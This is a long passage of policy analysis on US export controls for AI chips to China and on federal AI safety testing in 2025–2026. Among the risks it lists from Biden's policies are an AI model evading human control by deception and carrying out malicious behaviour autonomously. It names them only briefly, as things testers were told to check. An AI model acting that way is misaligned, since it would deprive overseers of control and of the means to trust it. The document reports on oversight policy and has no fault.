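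In mid-July, Nvidia said the government had assured it of licences to export the H20. Lutnick told reporters that the administration had included the chip in its trade deal over magnets. Rush Doshi, who worked on China for Biden's NSC, gave a different account in a December 2025 Council on Foreign Relations briefing, *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*. He said Beijing had never asked for the chip and later thanked Washington for releasing it unprompted.

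Both accounts could be accurate, because one side in a negotiation can offer something the other didn't request. Lutnick was in office and close to the decision, so his statement deserves weight, but he also had a reason to present a concession as part of a bargain. If Doshi is right, Nvidia's lobbying is a more likely explanation. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told Semafor that he thought "some CEOs talked the president into it".

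In August Trump agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell the restricted chips in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. He called the H20 "an old chip" and "obsolete", words that two analysts recognised from Nvidia's private talking points. An unnamed administration official defended the deal by saying that nobody had needed a licence for the H20 under Biden, so the government still controlled it more tightly than before. That was correct, but in April the same administration had decided that the chip was too risky to sell.

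At the same press conference Trump suggested he might allow a version of Nvidia's next-generation B300 with its performance cut by 30 to 50 per cent. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, calculated that even a B300 cut by half would outperform the H100 that Biden had banned. Saif Khan, who helped design Biden's controls, objected that Chinese companies could make up the difference by buying more chips. Two chips at half speed can do roughly the work of one at full speed, though they use more electricity and need more connections between them, so limiting each chip's performance achieves little without also limiting the number sold.

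Commerce also tightened some controls that summer. On 29 August it announced that Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix would need individual licences to send chipmaking equipment to their own subsidiaries in China.

### What Krishnan meant by winning

On 23 July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips and cloud services to models and applications. The order was meant to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. It did not repeal any limits on China, and exporters in the programme still had to obey the chip rules.

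Krishnan said at an Axios event in September that the race covers the entire "stack" of chips, models and applications, and that America wins if most of the world uses the American stack. He wanted this for economic dominance and national security. He suggested that one way to measure progress would be to count tokens, the fragments of text that AI models process, and see whose technology processed them. That would be hard to do, especially for Chinese systems.

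Keeping China behind is a different goal from raising American market share, because it concerns the gap between the best American and Chinese systems, whoever uses them. The two goals are compatible in most of the world. If a Brazilian bank buys American chips to run an American model, American market share rises and no Chinese laboratory benefits. The goals conflict over sales to China.

Suppose the world does 100 units of AI work. American models on American chips do 70 of them, and Chinese models on Chinese chips do the other 30. The United States then sells chips to Chinese companies, which move 20 of their 30 units onto American hardware. Better chips also make Chinese models cheaper and more capable, so 10 units of work shift from American models to Chinese ones.

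| | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Work on American chips | 70 | 90 |
| Work on American models | 70 | 60 |

America has nearly won on chips but is losing ground on models, and the gap between the best systems has probably narrowed as well. Dario Amodei objected at the same event that selling chips to China helps to improve Chinese models, even if the chips are a generation old. Chris McGuire, the former NSC official, agreed at the Council on Foreign Relations briefing that American technology should "flood the zone". But he wanted to export American chips in American clouds running American models, and thought that supplying Chinese clouds might undercut that.

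Krishnan replied to Amodei that Nvidia's sales take revenue from Huawei and so slow its technical progress. Nvidia may take buyers from Huawei if Huawei has chips it can't sell, but if Huawei already sells every chip it can make, Nvidia's chips add to China's total. Lutnick told lawmakers in June 2025 that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than Chinese companies wanted. If his figure was right, Huawei could sell all it made, and Krishnan's argument was weak for 2025. Sacks disputed this kind of estimate and criticised Biden's rules for assuming that China couldn't produce enough chips to export any.

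Beijing's behaviour gives Krishnan better support. Shortly before the event, the Chinese government told its large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, which makes sense if it thought those purchases were holding back its own chipmakers. But the instruction also means that the US may be unable to make the Chinese market depend on American chips. Horowitz said at the briefing that attempts to drive out China's own producers by flooding its market had failed for every other product over the past twenty or thirty years.

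Krishnan's goal of winning market share is more attractive if AGI is a long way off. In an ordinary industry, customers who build their systems on one company's products tend to stay for years. If AI able to do most cognitive work is coming in 2028, market share in 2027 matters much less than who builds that AI first.

But people who expected powerful AI soon supported the export programme too. Chhabra, by then at Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee on 2 December 2025 that powerful AI would be built during Trump's term. In his written statement, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), he praised the administration for promoting the American stack abroad. He asked only that the exports include the whole stack and that America not "power China's AI stack". Support for the export order is therefore poor evidence of a person's timelines. The argument over chips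 for China is better evidence, though Anthropic also had a commercial interest in keeping Chinese competitors short of computing power.

### The H200 approval

Chhabra also urged the senators to resist pressure to sell China chips such as the H200. Six days later, Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China. McGuire told the briefing that the H200 was the best chip of Nvidia's previous generation and about six times as powerful as anything then available in China. According to Huawei's published plans, it would not have a comparable chip until 2028, and its next chip would be worse than its current one. Trump did not approve sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Kratsios had said in July that the "highest-end semiconductors" must stay out of China, and Trump's decision was consistent with that if the phrase meant only the newest generation.

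Commerce turned the announcement into a rule in January 2026, replacing the presumption of refusal with a case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Exports could not reduce the production available to American customers, Chinese buyers had to screen their own users, and independent testers in the United States had to check the chips. Nvidia also had to pay a 25 per cent tariff when the chips entered the United States on their way to China. Officials probably made the charge an import tariff because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

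The rule capped shipments to China and Macau at 50 per cent of the quantity sold to American customers for use in the United States. If Americans had bought a million chips, Chinese buyers could have bought 500,000, a third of the combined total. The cap guaranteed that American buyers got more of these chips than Chinese buyers, but it set no fixed limit on how much computing power China could build up, because the allowance grew with American demand.

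Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the Commerce bureau that wrote the rule, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". In his announcement, Trump stressed jobs and national security. Neither man gave a view on how soon AI would become transformative. Doshi thought the economic case was weak, because Nvidia's Taiwanese manufacturer used the same factories to make chips for both countries, and American customers already wanted every chip it could make. The condition protecting American supply was partly an answer to that objection.

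Observers disagree about whether the approval was part of a trade bargain. Reuters, in a report reprinted by Republic World as *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, refers to a licensing agreement "negotiated by Washington and Beijing" but also credits months of lobbying by Huang. Doshi says the approval was not part of an exchange, because Trump and Xi had settled soybeans and critical minerals weeks earlier.

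### Chip sales by December 2026

The US government approved ten Chinese buyers for the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. China then restricted imports to protect its own chipmakers. By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. By McGuire's comparison, the chips in Hong Kong had the computing power of about 3.6 million of the best chips available in China a year earlier.

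Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of the H200 and related chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them, and gave no reason. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, Nvidia had also sought permission to sell Blackwell chips, but the administration never granted it.

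By then the argument in Washington had moved from direct sales to chips that reached China through other countries. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had reportedly bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips, was under investigation for illegally passing some to China. It said there was no evidence of this. US intelligence suspected one of its executives, Alice Huang, of spying for China, which Beijing denied. Jensen Huang lost his job for eleven days that November because of reports that he had had an affair with her. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) quotes his testimony that he did not believe she was a spy or that he had ever given her confidential information.

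Caputo and Curi (2026) reported in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* that Trump had approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Lutnick had delayed it each time. Their six unnamed sources had heard the discussions or been briefed on them. By this account, Lutnick warned in the Oval Office that the restrictions would start a trade war with China, and the other officials there answered that China was already doing what he feared. Trump telephoned Musk, who sided with the other officials. After the group left the room, Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back".

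In a related report, *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security*, Curi and Caputo (2026) wrote that Bessent had challenged Lutnick at a White House meeting. Commerce denied this, but two days later Bessent complained on television that "Commerce has the pen" and said that his own deputy had been pushing for months to restrict Megaspeed. Ball had described the power of whoever holds the pen on a strategy document, and here holding the pen apparently let a cabinet secretary delay what the president had approved. Curi and Caputo also found that Commerce had added no companies to the Entity List in more than a year.

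In July 2025 Bessent's priority was trade talks, which were a reason for not replacing the diffusion rule. But by late 2026 he wanted tighter enforcement, and Lutnick was the one worried about trade. Nobody has reported that either man's view of AGI played a part.

Bessent's side soon got a rule of its own when Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced new limits on remote access to chips on 15 November. BIS (2026) described them as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the NSC. Agencies rarely credit their rules to others, and in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale interpreted the phrase as a sign of the split between departments. The announcement used "super intelligence" for AI throughout, as Trump had ordered in September, and contained no forecast of how AI would develop.

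Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them legally in other countries. Data centres for this purpose opened in Southeast Asia, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with Chinese headquarters or parent companies. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its calculations. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H200s.

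The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. For the UAE, it makes an exception for organisations that officials have already approved (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The same rule formally repealed Biden's diffusion rule, eighteen months after Commerce stopped enforcing it. The repeal also removed the diffusion rule's limits on model weights, though controls on AI models returned in another form in 2026.

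Law firms disagree about how large a change this is. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) called it the administration's most significant effort yet to regulate AI exports, and compared it in the title to the rule that Trump's officials had dropped. But the new measure does not cap any country's total. A Malaysian company that serves only Malaysians may have to apply for a licence, but it doesn't have to compete for a share of a national allowance.

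Trump met Xi in Shenzhen three days after the rule came out. Earlier that week, when asked about the divisions in his administration, he said, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there," according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China threatened countermeasures against the rule. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month, and the wider trade truce ran until 10 January 2027.

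On 29 November Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said that Washington would tighten the controls further if it confirmed that the most advanced chips had reached China, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Neither the new rule nor his condition for a tighter one depended on how close AGI was.

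### The loss of specialists

Between April and July 2025 the administration dismantled most of the offices that ran chip policy under Biden. In April, after meeting the far-right activist Laura Loomer, Trump fired David Feith, the NSC's senior director for technology, whom he had appointed months earlier. The NSC then closed Feith's whole directorate and replaced it with a supply-chain team. In July the State Department closed the office that had coordinated its work on chips and AI. According to The Wire China, the Bureau of Industry and Security lost at least 30 per cent of its export policy and licensing staff through budget cuts and resignations.

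One former official told the magazine that the result was like building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists". A former State Department official said that decisions on AI had moved to a few people in the White House and Commerce, particularly Lutnick and Sacks. Three people said that the bureau had been sidelined and that Kessler had limited access to Lutnick. The bureau's staff did not help draft that May's software restrictions.

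Many of these critics had built the system that Trump's officials took apart, so they had reason to think it essential. A State Department spokesperson said the reorganisation had sped up decisions without harming core abilities. But the administration took a year and a half to replace the diffusion rule, which fits the critics' account.

Losing staff sometimes hurt Chinese buyers, however. Licence approvals almost stopped, leaving tens of thousands of applications waiting and denying Chinese companies chips and machines they might otherwise have received. The shortage of experts seems to have tightened routine policy by accident, while the president's decisions became looser and less predictable. If Trump had set out to loosen the controls because he thought AGI was distant, he would have wanted enough staff to process the licences.

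### Which explanations the decisions favour

The two H20 decisions are the hardest to explain by officials' beliefs about AGI. The administration restricted the chip in April 2025 and agreed to release it in July, with Sacks, Krishnan and Kratsios in place both times. GPT-5, which Krishnan treated as proof that AGI was not imminent, came out in August, after both decisions. If these officials' view of AGI stayed the same from April to July, it can't explain the reversal. They may have privately changed their minds that spring, but there is no evidence that they did. During those months China used its rare earths as leverage and Huang lobbied Trump, and either could account for the change.

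The end of the diffusion rule is easier to attribute to beliefs about AGI, because Sacks demanded it and got it within a week. But other pressures are enough to explain it. Nvidia had attacked the rule since January, and Trump wanted to sell chips to Gulf governments whose purchases the rule would have capped. Sacks argued publicly that trustworthy buyers should be allowed to buy, and Sullivan would have disputed only how strictly to define "trustworthy".

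Nvidia's lobbying is the most convincing explanation for the decision to allow H200 sales. A trade bargain with China is less likely, because Beijing refused to let most of the chips in. Lobbying doesn't always succeed, however, since Huang failed to prevent the April restriction and never obtained permission to sell Blackwell chips. The refusal to allow Blackwell sales fits continuity with Biden's policy, but the H200 approval does not, because Biden's officials had refused to allow sales of chips that powerful.

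Trade explains the software restrictions almost entirely and probably contributed to the H20's return. It may also explain why Lutnick held back in 2026, if Caputo and Curi's sources are right. The loss of specialists made it easier for trade and lobbying to determine policy.

A belief about Chinese industry did matter. According to Caputo and Curi, Huang largely convinced Trump and Lutnick that selling China weaker chips is good for American security, because it keeps China dependent and discourages it from developing its own. Someone who accepted this and thought China was about to make chips as good as the H200 could approve its sale while expecting AGI in 2028. A long AGI timeline would still have made the risk easier to accept, so Sacks and Krishnan's scepticism may have made Huang's argument more persuasive.

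If anyone in the government argued that the H200 was safe to sell because AGI was far off, Lutnick's communications about Nvidia's licences are a likely place to find evidence of it. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, both Democrats, demanded in November 2026 that he preserve them, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*. Lutnick had reportedly agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December.

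## Safety testing and government adoption of AI before and after

Nvidia and Beijing had no real stake in Biden's testing policy, so the main remaining explanations for what happened to it are the advisers' beliefs, Republican politics and the loss of specialists. The documents help distinguish between these because Trump's officials explained most of their changes and left much unchanged.

### The reporting duties of 2023

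Biden signed the executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023) on 30 October 2023. Its strictest provisions relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Companies building or planning to build a "dual-use foundation model" had to keep the government informed about their training runs and how they protected the model's weights from theft, and give it the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

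The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden's officials gave three examples of such risks: helping amateurs make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyber attacks, and evading human control by deception. People usually associate the third with AGI, though a system could deceive its operators without being general.

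Nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be before training it, so the order used the amount of computation as a stand-in until Commerce set its own criteria. Companies had to report models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or 10^23 if they trained them mainly on biological sequence data. The threshold for computing clusters was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size could perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days. No publicly known model had used that much computation by October 2023, so Biden's officials were preparing for the next generation of models.

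A fixed threshold like this goes out of date. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, a company in 2026 could use an eighth of the computation to match a 2023 model trained at the threshold, and would not have to report it. To address this, Biden's Commerce Secretary was supposed to revise the conditions regularly.

To justify these duties, officials had to believe that larger models would be more capable and possibly more dangerous, but they didn't have to believe in AGI. The Energy Department's testing tools likewise had to cope only with "near-term extrapolations" of what AI systems could already do. Most of the order's eight guiding principles concerned other things, including workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy.

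### The institute and the 2024 memorandum

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to give AISI access to their major new models before and after release. AISI had no power to stop a release.

Biden put its work on a firmer footing on 24 October 2024 with a memorandum, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The 2023 order had required officials to write it, and it ran to nearly 40 pages, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. Biden made the institute the government's main point of contact with AI companies on safety testing and gave it 180 days to test at least two frontier models before their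 release, if companies cooperated. Its testers had to look for four abilities in particular:

- aiding cyber attacks
- speeding up the development of biological or chemical weapons
- carrying out malicious behaviour autonomously
- automating the development and deployment of other models with such abilities

The fourth item was the closest the memorandum came to testing for the start of a rapid take-off. Other agencies had to build classified tests. The National Security Agency (NSA) had 120 days to develop tests of whether a model could help with cyber attacks, and the Energy Department had to check models for nuclear and radiological dangers.

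Biden also wanted agencies to use AI faster, and warned that the United States otherwise risked "losing ground to strategic competitors". A working group from the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had 210 days to recommend quicker ways of buying AI, including from companies that had never sold to the government. In the memorandum, Biden also declared it a national security priority to make it easier for foreign AI experts to work in the United States.

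In return for faster adoption, agencies had to accept safeguards. For example, if an intelligence agency wanted a model to help decide which visa applicants to investigate, and officials classed this as a "high-impact" use, the agency would have to weigh the benefits against the risks, check the quality of the data, test the system, look for unlawful discrimination, train its staff and monitor the results. It would also have to list the system in a yearly inventory, though it could seek a waiver from some of these steps if they interfered with a critical mission. Some other uses were forbidden.

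Biden's memorandum made a cautious forecast. It said that nobody could predict technological change with certainty, but that the forces behind recent progress showed "little sign of abating" and AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose". This is the scaling theory that McGuire described, in official language and without a date. Sullivan later said he had used a planning assumption of this kind. Because the agencies negotiated the wording, the passage is better evidence of what the administration as a whole would accept than of what Buchanan or anyone else privately expected.

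### The first week of 2025

Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It was the 59th item, (ggg), in a list of Biden's actions that he revoked together, according to the notes to the US Code that Counsel Stack reprints. Because the order was repealed in bulk, and Republicans had promised to revoke it before Trump named any AI advisers, the repeal had little to do with those advisers' opinions about AGI.

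When Trump revoked Biden's order, the reporting duties ended, and so did an instruction to write rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. Biden's officials had based that instruction partly on an order Trump himself issued on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term.

The White House (2025) went further three days later by ordering an immediate review of everything agencies had done under the revoked order. The review covered the 2024 memorandum because Biden had issued it to fulfil one of the order's requirements. Some people had expected the memorandum to fare better, and the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, had pointed out that national security policy tends to continue from one administration to the next and that parts of the memorandum suited Trump's first-term policies.

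The memorandum survived the review, at least for the time being. Sullivan correctly said in mid-2025 that the new administration had not discarded it. The reviewers may have approved of it, or they may have had more urgent work.

The institute also survived, because Commerce had created it and the 2023 order had not mentioned it by name. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February, but directors often leave soon after an election. The different instructions her successor received in June are stronger evidence of a change in policy.

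### Lutnick renames the institute

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that censorship and regulation had been used for too long "under the guise of national security" and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He did not mention AGI, timelines or exaggerated predictions.

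Lutnick's complaint fits the 2023 order better than the institute. Only the order's reporting duties had been compulsory, and Trump had already repealed them. The institute's tests and guidance were voluntary, although voluntary guidance can become hard to ignore if courts, insurers or large customers start treating it as good practice. Lutnick gave no example of the institute censoring anybody.

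The new centre's duties overlapped heavily with its predecessor's. CAISI would be the industry's main point of contact for testing, make voluntary agreements with AI developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that might threaten national security. It stayed within NIST. Lutnick did not cancel or mention the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed. He added the tasks of looking for hidden back doors in adversaries' AI systems and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

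Commentators therefore described the same announcement in opposite ways. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation, speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented it as the institute continuing its core mission under a new name.

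MacKenzie's description matches the list of duties more closely. Carvao is right about the tone, but he overstates the old institute's concern with the distant future, since Biden had told it to evaluate "current and near-future" systems. Carvao has a better case on the choice of risks. Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". His list left out autonomous behaviour and the ability to build other dangerous models, both of which were in Biden's memorandum.

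An official who thought that AGI was far away would probably make this cut, but so might a manager who wanted to spend a small office's limited budget on dangers that testers already knew how to measure. The words "such as" also left CAISI free to test for other things.

### What the Action Plan asked of CAISI

Seven weeks later Trump published the AI Action Plan. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, supports the repeal of the 2023 order because the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", and says AI is too important to "smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". People could hold this position whether they expected AI to remain an ordinary technology for decades or thought the most important part was still to come. Dean Ball, the plan's main drafter, seems to have thought the latter.

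One heading in the *AI Action Plan* called for the government to lead in "Evaluating National Security Risks in Frontier Models". Under the plan, CAISI was to help federal agencies run their own evaluations, bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods, and help gather intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. It was also to test Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points.

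The plan also called for research on problems that worry people who expect AGI. It acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It recommended a programme on interpretability (understanding a model's inner workings) and on systems for keeping AI under control, which the Defense Department's research agency DARPA would run with CAISI's help. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* also highlighted a proposed "hackathon", in which outsiders would hunt for weaknesses in AI systems. The stated reason for this work was that the armed forces can't rely on a system whose behaviour they can't predict.

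Concerns about speech drove several other changes. NIST was to remove references to misinformation, diversity programmes and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. On the day he published the plan, Trump also signed an order that language models used by the federal government should be neutral and not "manipulate responses in favour of ideological dogmas", according to Computer Weekly. These changes have no obvious connection to AGI timelines.

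The plan's approach to jobs was closer to Sullivan's thinking than to the advisers' public statements. A new research centre in the Labor Department would plan for "a range of potential AI impact levels". This suggests that officials were less certain than Vance had sounded in Paris, where he said AI would never replace people.

Adoption was the central theme of *America's AI Action Plan*. It argued that AI was now held back by slow uptake, especially in large, established organisations, rather than by a shortage of good models, and it called for a "try-first" culture. The government's purchasing agency later launched USAi, a service that lets federal agencies try AI models for free, according to Fox News. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counted 103 recommendations in the plan and found that a majority had made publicly verifiable progress by late August 2026.

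### The memorandum is replaced

Biden's memorandum stayed in force for more than sixteen months of Trump's second term, until Trump rescinded it on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He complained that earlier administrations had slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy" and made the armed forces dangerously dependent on single suppliers. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), also said that Biden's memorandum had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates".

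The accusation about suppliers poorly describes what Biden ordered. He had told the working group on purchasing to make sure the government could choose from a wide range of AI systems in a competitive market. Agencies may still have ended up relying on one company, but the White House did not say which company it meant or how the memorandum had caused the problem.

Trump, like Biden, wanted the newest models in use quickly. He gave agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that military and intelligence staff could use the most advanced models from several companies. He also ordered agencies to make sure that, without the government's knowledge and approval, no company could switch off or significantly alter an AI system the armed forces depended on. Agencies would end contracts with companies that repeatedly violated the new policy.

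The safeguards became much more general under Trump. An agency that wanted to use AI to help with visa applicants would still have to obey the Constitution and privacy law, and its head would be accountable for the system. Trump's memorandum did not repeat Biden's steps for high-impact uses or his yearly inventory, but it gave officials 90 days to write a detailed policy on how security agencies should govern their use of AI. A classified annex was due by the same deadline, so the public can't see all the rules.

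Trump's memorandum contains many requirements to test AI, but nearly all concern whether a system works reliably and securely for the agency using it. Biden had also wanted to know whether a model would be dangerous in someone else's hands, and he gave Commerce's institute the leading role in finding out. Trump's memorandum names neither Commerce nor CAISI. *What Trump's Frontier Models EO & AI National Security Memo Mean* (DeCesare, 2026) notes that Trump had dealt with dangerous models separately three days before the memorandum, in an executive order that created a framework for assessing frontier models.

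Critics and supporters of tighter rules disagreed about where policy was heading. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, accused Trump of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. But Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, written for the Arms Control Association, took the two June documents together as a sign of a more cautious policy. EPIC was mainly concerned with how the government uses AI on people, where Trump removed safeguards, while Klare also considered what the government wanted from the companies that build AI.

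### The two sets of policies side by side

| Biden's provision | What Trump's officials did | Result | Reason they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies report large training runs, security measures, test results and computing clusters | Revoked in January 2025 | Dropped | Regulation |
| Cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models | Revoked the instruction in January 2025 | Dropped | Regulation |
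| AISI as the companies' contact for testing | Made it CAISI in June 2025 | Renamed | Regulation, speech |
| Voluntary agreements and unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Gave the same work to CAISI | Kept | National security |
| Tests for autonomous behaviour and for building other dangerous models | Left them off CAISI's list | Weakened | A focus on "demonstrable risks" |
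| Tests for discrimination, privacy and free expression | Left them off CAISI's list and planned to revise NIST's guide | Dropped | Speech |
| Classified cyber and nuclear tests of models | Left Biden's text in force until June 2026 | Kept in 2025 | None specific to the tests |
| Research on understanding and controlling AI | Proposed a DARPA programme | Kept | Reliable military use |
| Chief AI officers in agencies | Proposed a formal council for them | Kept | Efficient government |
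| Faster adoption by security agencies | Ordered it again in June 2026, with fewer conditions | Kept | Competition |
| Banned uses, and safeguards for high-impact uses | Replaced them with general duties in June 2026, with details to follow | Kept in 2025, then weakened | Bureaucracy, "ideological mandates" |
| Recruiting foreign AI experts as a security priority | Left it out of the 2026 memorandum | Kept on paper in 2025, then dropped | None |

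Trump's officials dropped the compulsory provisions first. Everything they kept was either voluntary for companies or an instruction to the government. A party opposed to regulation would do this whatever its members thought about AGI.

### What the changes needed from beliefs about AGI

Trump's officials did not cite doubt about AGI as a reason for any of these changes. They might have held that view and kept it out of official documents, but Sacks and Krishnan were both publicly attacking predictions of AGI on X within weeks of the Action Plan. If they thought their doubts justified cutting back on safety testing, the plan was an obvious place to say so, though Ball, who drafted it, would probably have disagreed with them. Biden's officials didn't justify their policies by the approach of AGI either.

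Safety testing doesn't need a short timeline. Suppose that testing a new model for two weeks costs its maker $20 million in delayed sales. Without the test, there is one chance in a thousand that the model will help somebody to cause $50 billion of damage, and the test would prevent this half of the time. On average the test saves

0.001 × 0.5 × $50 billion = $25 million

which is more than it costs. Every number in the calculation concerns one model and its present abilities. Cole, the invented official who thought AGI distant but feared that AI could help someone to make a pathogen, would come to the same answer as a colleague who expected AGI in 2028.

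Timelines matter more for tests that nobody needs yet. A good test of whether a model can develop its own successors takes time to write and isn't useful until models are close to being able to do so. An official who expects that in three years should start immediately, while one who expects it in thirty can reasonably wait. Disbelief in AGI therefore explains Lutnick's omission of autonomy better than it explains the other changes. But this was a single omission from a list that he left open, and the Action Plan called for research on controlling AI only seven weeks later.

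The repeal of the reporting duties is harder to interpret. An official who expected AGI by 2028 would have had a strong reason to keep the government's only compulsory source of information about large training runs. Such an official might still have given it up if they believed companies would share the information voluntarily, or that a later administration would use the order to control what models say. Doubt about AGI probably made the repeal seem less risky to people who already wanted it.

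Officials with opposite expectations about AI wanted it adopted quickly. Krishnan thought the race was about market share, so slow adoption meant losing the race. Sullivan thought transformative AI might arrive within a few years, and he worried that the armed forces would not know how to use it. The June 2026 memorandum promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over every adversary. That phrase fits the China hawks better than it fits Sacks, who had argued in 2025 that no AI company was staying ahead of its rivals.

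## Policy after the sceptical advisers left in 2026

David Sacks gave up his White House post in late March 2026 and Sriram Krishnan left his at the end of June, while Trump remained president. By November, chip limits and model testing had both tightened, as expected if the advisers' doubts about AGI had been holding them back. But the timing is weak evidence of the advisers' influence, because other things happened in the same period. In April, weeks after Sacks left his post, a new Anthropic model called Mythos frightened officials with its ability to find flaws in software. Sacks also kept a role as co-chair of the president's science and technology council and could still reach Trump by telephone.

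### The response to Mythos

Anthropic at first offered Mythos to about 50 companies. The White House opposed its plan to raise the number to 120, mainly on security grounds, according to Platformer's column *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. If each company had a 0.5 per cent chance of letting the model fall into the wrong hands, the chance of at least one leak would be about 22 per cent with 50 companies and 45 per cent with 120. But every company left out has to search for its own flaws without the best tool.

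The Wall Street Journal reported that one senior official compared Mythos to a wildly flashing red warning light and that officials were on calls around the clock for several days, according to a summary by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (*白宮AI內鬥曝光！黃仁勳等人直接找上川普遊說 屢擋監管惹不滿*).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent feared that attacks using AI could severely damage American banks, a concern that did not depend on believing AGI was near. For example, if a bank needs 30 days to install the repair for a newly announced flaw and criminals need 45 days to work out how to exploit it, the bank finishes with 15 days to spare. If a model cuts the criminals' work to one day, the bank is open to attack for 29 days each time a flaw is announced.

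Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had rarely been involved in daily AI policy. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported in June that she was receptive to Bessent's concerns and helped to reopen communication with Anthropic. Relations had been bad because Anthropic refused to change its Pentagon contract to allow "all lawful use" of its models, and the administration responded by trying to label the company a "supply chain risk". In early May, some officials were phasing out Anthropic's models over six months while others were expanding the government's use of Mythos. The National Security Agency was using it to look for flaws in Microsoft products. The dispute may also explain why Trump's June memorandum on national security complained that the armed forces had become dependent on single suppliers.

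### Reviews of new models

That same week in May, Google, Microsoft and xAI said they would give the government early access to their models for CAISI to review. Lutnick had told CAISI in 2025 to keep making voluntary agreements with developers, so Platformer slightly overstated the shift when it called this the revival of a Biden-era idea that Trump's officials had once mocked. What changed was that more companies took part and very senior officials now cared about the results. By October the government had reviewed the top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026).

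CAISI was poorly equipped to carry out the reviews. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. The centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. These details come from Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), which also found that the centre had stopped publishing its research. In August, Congress began asking why it had stopped.

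The centre also has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told the news agency that its staff now report informally to an office in the White House. Critics worry that politics could influence its findings, but others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Without published results, outsiders can't tell whether a review has ever changed or delayed a release.

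### Sacks's telephone call

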